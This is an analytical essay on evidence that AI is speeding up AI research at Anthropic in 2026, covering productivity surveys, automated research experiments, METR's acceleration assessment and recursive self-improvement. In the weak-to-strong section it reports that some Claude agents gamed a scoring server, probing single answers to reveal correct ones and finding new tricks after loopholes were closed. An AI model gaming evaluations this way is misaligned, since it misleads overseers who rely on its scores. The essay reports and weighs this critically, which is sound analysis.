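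That slowdown was measured with far weaker models than those of 2026. Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with 57 developers. The ten who returned from the earlier study took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the measured one.

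The experiment is more useful as evidence about self-reports. Producing four times as much means that each task takes 25 percent of the time. If Anthropic employees overestimated the time they saved by 40 percentage points, each task really took 65 percent of the time, and the speedup was about 1.5. An error of 10 points would leave a speedup of 2.9. There is no reason to expect the 2025 error to apply exactly to another group using better models, but a small error in estimating time saved can greatly inflate a large claimed speedup.

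People may also save time on work that matters little. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April and asked separately about speed and about the value of what they produced. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians on three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved a week, but she might not have thought it worth building without AI.

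In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, and Favaro and Clark present it as work that nobody would have done otherwise. If so, Anthropic had not considered the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time. The poll was worded to exclude such work by covering only projects people would have done anyway, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may still think of the tasks they do now.

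METR's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and they were also guessing. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such guesses had been. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

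A separate METR analysis starts from the code instead of people's impressions. METR (2026) used the formula

U = M^β

where U is how many times more research a person produces, M is how many times more code, and β is the share of the person's time that goes to coding. With eight times the code and half the time spent coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula treats code and other work as fairly easy substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. It also assumes that AI does nothing for the other half of the work, which METR calls pessimistic. With an elasticity of 0.5, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, the same numbers give 1.8. If eight times as many lines contain only four times as much useful code, the results fall to 2.0 and 1.6.

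These calculations suggest that a typical researcher at Anthropic had become perhaps 1.5 to 3 times as productive. That is still a large gain, but it may not shorten the time between models nearly as much, because a researcher who writes code faster still waits for chips and training runs. Amodei told Patel in February that coding models were speeding up the whole process by 15 to 20 percent.

### Experiments with a score to beat

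Anthropic's research also includes work with a goal that is already set. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

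Favaro and Clark call this performance superhuman, and for this task they are probably right. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have already worked hard on the programs that train Claude, so those programs have much less waste to remove. Favaro and Clark warn against reading the result as a real-world training speedup. Because the task stayed the same, the comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52. The comparison shows rapid improvement at work that a computer can score.

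A more ambitious project concerned a problem in AI safety known as weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, so researchers study whether a weak model can teach a stronger one without dragging it down to its own level. They score the result as

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, W is the teacher's own accuracy, and C is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If W is 60 percent and C is 80 percent, a student that reaches 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

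In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, trained small models to test them, and shared findings and code through a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23.

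The comparison was uneven. The two humans tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to a server that returned a score, which let them practice on the test itself. Some agents cheated, for example by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to close the loopholes. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected such entries and disqualified them.

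The agents' best method carried over to other problems. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human result on code. Their next-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code.

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues names one that had scored 0.78. If the technical report is right, the method that scored 0.97 was never tried at production scale, so the failure is little evidence against it. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the 0.78 method badly. They also write that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, which would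 make their discoveries less useful to a company building a much larger model.

Favaro and Clark describe the project as open-ended research in which people did little more than set the direction. They gave each agent a different starting hint, such as to look inside the model or to change the weight of the training examples. But without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best score was below 0.7, a little under three times the human one. The team had also chosen a problem that Anthropic calls "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success. A later project described by Anthropic, in which Claude trained models to avoid failures such as deception and flattery, also used public benchmarks to measure success.

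### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that could not be scored automatically. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for analyzing tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for use of the model and further money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

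They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, as well as reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they handled failure badly. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on weak tests. It then spent much of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no solution of the kind existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

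The agent working on personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again, though both stopped with more than half their model budget unused.

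Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who asked whether AI could slow science. The team discloses that some of its members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A software fault made the agents lose their working memory several times. The team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different setup and found similar failures. It could not use Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

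Wen and colleagues' agents did far better than Kirgis and colleagues' agents, with about the same amount of time and a slightly older model. They had other advantages, including nine copies working together and a larger budget, but the most important difference was probably that they could see a score, which helped them decide when to abandon an idea. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge without a score whether an idea had failed or only their test of it, and they judged poorly.

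### The test of next steps

Favaro and Clark describe one direct test of such judgment. Anthropic searched records of researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026, on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track. Anthropic then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

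Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a win rate of 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this and report a check on another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

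Together, the two results allow a rough calculation. Let d be the share of decisions that are detours, and suppose that every other decision resembles the 127 strong ones. Claude's suggestion would be better in

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of all cases. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to 24 percent. Claude would beat the researcher more than half the time only if d were above 68 percent, and researchers who went astray that often would not get much done. Many real decisions are neither detours nor especially good, so the calculation is only a guide, but it shows how much the selection of cases matters.

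The check also rules out a constant preference for Claude's style, since a judge with that bias would have preferred it in the 127 cases too. Hindsight is still a problem, because the judge had information about how the human's choice turned out. Nobody carried out Claude's suggestion, so it could not have failed. This helps Claude in the cases where the human failed and hurts it in those where the human succeeded.

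The test is reasonable evidence that Claude can give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but weak evidence that it should lead the research. It also covers only part of research taste, since deciding what to try next when a training run crashes is different from deciding whether the run was worth starting. Favaro and Clark say that people still have better research taste. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues relied on weak tests and did not start over when their approach failed, even though someone else had chosen the problem.

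### Whether incremental work is enough

Favaro and Clark argue that AI can drive progress without much taste. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this. They quote Edison's remark that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration, and say machines are taking over the perspiration. They think large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a team can run and how soon it gets results.

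They are right that much of the work is routine, and making it easier to carry out is valuable even if people keep choosing the goals. But breakthroughs can be rare and still contribute a lot. Every leading language model now uses the Transformer, so years of incremental work have built on that one idea. Incremental work also requires choices, because a team that makes a system bigger will find more problems than it can investigate.

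Choosing good experiments matters more when chips limit how many a company can run. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. It gets five successes if one in twenty of its ideas works, and ten if a researcher with better taste raises that rate to one in ten. That is the same gain as doubling the number of chips. Once the chips are fully used, having Claude write the experiments' code ten times as fast wouldn't increase the successes in either case. Favaro and Clark's emphasis on resources therefore supports the opposing view as well as their own.

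After the weak-to-strong project, Anthropic suggested that an enormous number of ideas might also make up for a lack of taste. This worked when the agents were training tiny models in runs of less than two hours. But some questions arise only in models so large that one training run takes months, and nobody can try a thousand ideas on those. Trying many ideas should therefore help most with research that small experiments can settle. Nobody knows how much AI research is of this kind, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential for faster progress.

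Favaro and Clark also think that models may acquire taste. Models once failed to explain jokes or work out what another person believes, and later learned both. These examples are a good reason not to assume that models can't learn taste, but they don't prove that models will, because they leave out the skills that models still lack. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is the best evidence that models might learn it, though Favaro and Clark call that evidence narrow.

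### Amdahl's law inside the company

If AI speeds up only part of Anthropic's work, the rest limits the overall gain. The table applies Amdahl's law to different shares of work that stay at human speed, such as review and choosing a direction. The speedups of 8 and 52 come from the measures above and are only illustrative, since neither describes all of the company's other work.

| Work that stays at human speed | Rest 8 times as fast | Rest 52 times as fast | Rest instant |
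|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A quarter | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| A tenth | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 7.5 | 34 | 100 |

If review and direction take a quarter of the work, even a perfect assistant for everything else makes the company only four times as fast. If they take a tenth, the limit is ten times. Favaro and Clark write that setting the direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which would put the limit above 11 times, but they give no measurement of that fraction and don't include review in it.

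They do report that human code review had become a bottleneck. Review can limit progress more than the table suggests, because more code means more to review. Suppose an engineer spent 10 percent of her time in 2024 reading her colleagues' code. At the same reading speed, she would spend 80 percent of her time on review if there were eight times as much code, and all of it if there were ten times as much.

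Anthropic can avoid this limit if people read less carefully or if Claude does more of the reading. An automated Claude reviewer now examines each proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the result shows that Claude is a valuable addition to human review. Because the test left out the bugs that people catch, it doesn't show that Claude could replace them.

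Employees using Claude also came up with far more ideas for projects and tools than the company could pursue. This shifts work toward choosing among those ideas, which is the part Claude is weakest at.

Amdahl's law also helps explain why outside critics found the figures less impressive than Anthropic did. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University said that more AI-written code shows the technology to be helpful, but not "a great leap". A huge gain in one part of the work can produce only a modest gain overall. But his criticism doesn't cover the experiments on research, which are stronger evidence than the share of code written by AI. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". He may be right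 about their motives, but his complaint doesn't address the data.

Five days after the essay, Anthropic published a more restrained technical assessment of Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that the model "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automated AI research and development, and that METR's tests supported this conclusion. This is consistent with a model being superhuman at one part of an engineer's job, such as making a program faster.

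### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures, in one of which the trend stalls. Exponential growth may be the steep part of an S-shaped curve, or the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more data and compute. Shortages of chips or electricity could also halt progress. Even if progress stalls, they expect existing models to have large effects. In its first weeks, Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and repairing them then became the slow part of the work. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far kept rising. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since S-shaped curves also keep rising until they flatten, and judgment is among the hardest capabilities to measure.

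They think Anthropic is probably heading toward a future in which AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. They imagine a company of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, those numbers are hard to reconcile with the role they give people. A hundredfold gain leaves people at most 1 percent of the original work, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week, and a thousandfold gain leaves less than two and a half minutes. People could then give only the broadest direction, and AI would have to make most of the choices that now require taste.

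In the remaining scenario, AI takes over those choices too and begins to build its own successors. The speed of AI research would then depend on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to use it. People would mostly check what an AI-run laboratory was doing. Favaro and Clark are least certain about whether such systems would stay safe, which is one reason they want the world to have the option to pause.

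Even here, they accept the limit Amodei described in 2024. They expect an AI that can do AI research to be good at other sciences too, and think it could quickly bring many of the benefits described in *Machines of Loving Grace* in some fields. But no amount of intelligence can "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend", and drug trials and elections would still follow their own schedules even if a laboratory produced a new generation of AI every month.

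They expect robots to follow soon after self-improving AI, and robots would loosen some of the physical limits. Hospitals would still have to change how they work, and patients would have to trust the treatment.

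## September to November 2026: whether AI progress itself has sped up

The productivity figures that Anthropic published in June 2026 did not show whether its models were improving faster than before. More direct evidence came in the autumn. In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. On November 2 it warned investors that AI might soon accelerate its progress dramatically, and three days later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

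### The work, the researchers and the models

The share of research that AI does, the amount researchers get done, and the speed at which models improve are different measures. A large rise in one may cause only a small rise in the next.

Suppose an experiment takes ten hours, nine running on the company's chips and one in which a researcher gives Claude step-by-step instructions. A better model needs only one general instruction, which takes her fifteen minutes to write. Claude now leads the experiment instead of helping with it, but the result arrives only 45 minutes sooner. In principle, she could supervise four times as many experiments in the same working time. But if the company has no spare chips to run them on, it learns hardly more each month than before.

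Models also improve because companies train them on more compute each year, so faster research speeds up only part of their progress. Suppose half of a normal year's improvement comes from extra compute and half from better methods. If methods improved twice as fast, models would improve only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace of the models would require methods to improve three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally to research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, research output rises with the square root of labor. Researchers would then have to get nine times as much done, on the same chips, to double the pace of the models. Nobody knows the real weights, but under any plausible ones, model progress would speed up much less than the researchers' work.

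The average also hides differences between jobs. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists the specialists a self-improving AI would have to replace, including people who work out theory, write code, turn small test models into full-size ones, find training data and check that the finished model is safe. These jobs are not equally easy to automate, and by Amdahl's law the slowest would limit the overall speed.

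### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on September 17, 2026, sorts the company's model research and development by how independently Claude does the work. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Claude "collaborates" when it does large chunks of a task under close human direction. It "leads", a level Anthropic calls AL4, when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people still supervise it. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but no area Anthropic measured had become fully autonomous.

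ABC News also reports that about 90 percent of the work was done in collaboration with Claude. That must include the 26 percent that Claude leads, since the two figures add up to more than 100. Claude therefore did about 64 percent of the work under close direction and played a smaller part or none in the remaining 10 percent or so. Roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

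Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate the work, and they may misjudge how much a person contributed because some of a researcher's thinking never appears in the records. This casts more doubt on each month's figure than on the rise between them. If the rater overstated Claude's lead by half in both months, the true August figure would be about 17 percent, still far above February's. But if Anthropic had used a newer model to rate August than to rate February, the change of rater could account for some of the rise.

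Any such percentage also depends on how large and small tasks are weighted. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude would lead 26 percent of the tasks but only about 3 percent of the hours. Anthropic urged other developers to publish the same kind of figure with a public methodology, which would at least show how they weighted the tasks.

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and forecast that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes his forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A straight line from February through August 2026 gives similar dates, reaching 52 percent in February 2027, 78 percent in August and 100 percent around January 2028. But even at 100 percent, people would still supervise everything Claude did, so Claude leading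 all the work would fall short of full automation. The tasks Claude took over first were probably the easiest to hand over.

The index is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers came to trust Claude with whole tasks during 2026. But they might have done so without producing better models any sooner, like the researcher with the ten-hour experiment.

### A doubling as the threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company assesses it by asking whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and whether the doubling is sustained. The second condition matters because progress is uneven. If models normally gain 10 points a year on some index and a single breakthrough adds 9 more, they gain 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount. If they gain 10 the next year, the two-year average is only 1.45 times the usual pace.

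Anthropic publishes its assessments in risk reports and in the system cards that accompany new models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's case on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and Anthropic also relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

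By August, Anthropic was close to its own threshold of a twofold speedup. In the public version of that month's risk report, it acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic let METR read the private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

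With an estimate of 1.97 and a wide margin of error, the true figure is about as likely to be above two as below it. Anthropic had a reason to lean toward the lower side, so its public sentence was defensible as a best guess. But the sentence didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

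In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz puts the card's estimate at a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Because that is a minimum, it does not rule out 2 times and is compatible with higher estimates that came later. Anthropic's estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was 1.7 times.

### What METR measured

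METR had better access than outsiders usually get. Between August 12 and October 29, it put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw data on headcount, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the scores of unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

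The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch's original method assumes, in simplified form, that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If a is 0.1, a model 30 points above the difficulty scores 95 percent, and one 40 points above it scores 98. The ten-point gap between those two models hardly shows on that benchmark, but it would be obvious on a harder one. By fitting all the scores together, researchers can compare models that never took the same tests.

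On this index, Anthropic's models gained capability 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged that the pace in October 2026 was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the index may be misleading in ways the interval does not capture.

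Unreleased models made a large difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR examined three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the argument, still possible from public models alone, that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. They do weaken that argument considerably, because continued progress across several models looks less like a single jump. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the newer models are also why METR's figure exceeds the 1.7 in the Haiku card. Outsiders cannot test any of the three models.

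METR's estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first explanation is correct, part of the apparent acceleration is probably not real, whereas the second would cast less doubt on it.

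The estimated speed-up depends on the baseline as much as on the recent data. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the true earlier rate was 13 points, it is only about 1.5 times as fast. METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also acknowledged that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and it limits its claim to "well-specified tasks". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did well at engineering but badly at research without a score, which gives reason to take the second concern seriously.

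METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was still growing at roughly its old pace, so the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than progress overall. If compute had accounted for half of the earlier progress and still contributed the same amount each year, everything else would have had to improve 2.8 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

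### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His reason is plausible, since a list of methods that double the pace of research would be very valuable to a rival. But because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the case.

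Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. It may be, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to read it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team as well.

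METR depends on AI companies for access, and a report of rapid progress can be good publicity for a company about to sell shares. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close the July models were to the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. If so, their finding deserves somewhat more weight than one that confirmed what they expected.

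### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026, and called the number very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the added speed, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. With the measured speedup of 1.9, the figure for AI alone is about 1.7. At the same 80 percent share, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before for AI alone to have doubled it.

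Such a number is not directly comparable with Anthropic's threshold. The 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80 percent describes the end of that year. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share of the average is probably lower than its share of the current pace. The baseline also includes some help from AI, because researchers were already using Claude before October 2025. If that help had made progress 1.1 times as fast, a further speedup of 1.8 would make it nearly twice as fast as in a world without AI. The result also depends on how the causes combine. If they multiply instead of adding, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, rather than 1.8.

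The uncertainty in METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is much larger than the effect of all these adjustments. If AI accounted for 80 percent of the extra speed, its contribution would be anywhere from 1.24, a modest productivity gain, to 2.6, well past a doubling.

The attribution to AI rests partly on ruling out training compute and partly on employees' own estimates. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a whole company.

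Even if taken literally, the polls would show that little of a personal speedup carries over to progress on the models. If a twelvefold rise in productivity made progress 1.7 times as fast, the pace of progress grew with between the fourth and fifth root of each person's output. If productivity really rose threefold, the same speedup would correspond to about the square root. The threefold figure is easier to believe, given how badly people have judged their own time savings.

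A different survey suggests a smaller effect. The technical workers whom METR surveyed in the spring estimated that their work was 1.3 times as valuable with AI as without it in March 2025, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. They expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The multiplier therefore grew by a factor of about 1.5 between March 2025 and March 2026. If we take the square root again, research would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.24. The effect at Anthropic was probably larger, because the respondents worked in many places and Anthropic's researchers had earlier access to better models.

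A rival explanation for part of the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new method that people invented can therefore speed up progress. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so much of their effect falls within METR's baseline period. They explain an acceleration that began in 2024 better than a further one after October 2025.

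AI mostly assisted people in this work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. There were some signs that it would soon do more on its own. In February, Amodei had told Patel that he expected AI's speedup of the whole process to reach 40 percent in time. If METR's central figures are right, Anthropic passed that mark within eight months.

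### The warning to investors

Anthropic amended the risk section of its share prospectus on November 2, 2026. It added that its internal evaluations and its expectations of future models indicated that it might soon meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* points out that the warning was about future models. Anthropic had not identified any existing model as over the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data.

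The company also admitted that it had in the past noticed significant accelerations in its development only after they had happened, and might do so again. It warned that capabilities could advance faster than it could develop and test safeguards. Because the company may notice an acceleration late, its latest assessment could be out of date, which weakens any claim that the threshold has not been crossed.

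Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely for the fully autonomous design of future frontier models, without substantial human oversight or understanding, if and when this became technically possible. The Romanian news report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* quotes this passage at length. The passage distinguishes whether a model can build its successor from whether anyone can safely let it, two questions that forecasts often merge even though the ability may come before the safety.

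Companies have a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong, so a "may" in a prospectus is usually weak evidence. This passage is more informative than most because Anthropic tied it to its own evaluations and to a definition it had already published. Investors may still have read it as good news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version, Mowshowitz concluded that the core of the business plan was recursive self-improvement, without which, he reports, Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals.

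### How strong the feedback loop is

A doubled pace does not mean that the pace will keep doubling. Todd was skeptical in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written when Mythos was still the main evidence. He called Mythos a single data point that might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's later data countered Todd's point about compute, at least for Anthropic. METR's central estimate was well above Greenblatt's range, but its estimate with all developers included was 1.4, only just above the range.

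One year of data fits very different futures. Measure progress in years at the old pace, and suppose for simplicity that AI caused the whole acceleration. In one case, AI raised the pace to 1.9 at the start of the year and does not raise it further. The following year then also brings 1.9 years of progress. In the other case, every bit of progress adds in proportion to the pace of research:

dP/dt = 1 + bP

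where P is the progress made since October 2025 and b is the strength of the feedback. For P to reach 1.9 after one year, b has to be about 1.17. The pace at the end of that year would be 3.2 times the old one, and the following year would bring about 6 years of progress.

METR judged the pace in October 2026 to be about twice the old pace, and would not have been surprised if it had been three times. The strong feedback loop requires 3.2 times, so a steady doubling fits METR's central estimate better, although a weaker loop would fit too.

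The equation also assumes that improvements do not get harder to find. Suppose each generation of Claude makes research 1.3 times as fast, but the next generation needs 1.5 times as much research. The interval between generations then grows by a factor of 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15. If one model took twelve months, the next takes nearly fourteen, even though AI is helping more each time.

Suppose that Anthropic also adds chips and staff that make research another 1.3 times as fast per generation. The interval shrinks to 1.5/(1.3 × 1.3), or about 0.89 of the previous one. Progress accelerates, partly because of AI, but the acceleration would stop if the money for chips and staff ran out. The loop is self-sustaining only if each generation's contribution outweighs the extra difficulty by itself, which here requires a speedup of more than 1.5 times. So an observed acceleration, even one due mostly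 to AI, does not show that the loop could continue without growing investment.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. Mowshowitz relied partly on the finding when he wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. People still made the most important contributions to training, so the extrapolation also depends on AI acquiring skills it had not yet shown.

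### How the estimates fit together

The published estimates look more contradictory than they are.

| Estimate | What it describes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report, as METR calculated it | One leading indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 card | Anthropic's estimate in September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | Anthropic's estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
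| METR's index result | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's result for all developers | Models from the whole industry | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | Anthropic's pace in October, from all causes | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| AI's part of METR's index result | An 80 percent share of the extra speed | About 1.7 |

Anthropic's September finding of no sustained doubling and METR's November estimate of about twice the earlier pace could both be the result of careful work. METR had newer models and was estimating acceleration from every cause. The prospectus is consistent with both findings if "existing models" excludes the strongest internal ones, if Anthropic wanted the doubling to last longer before calling it sustained, or if the company counted only the part of the speedup that AI had caused.

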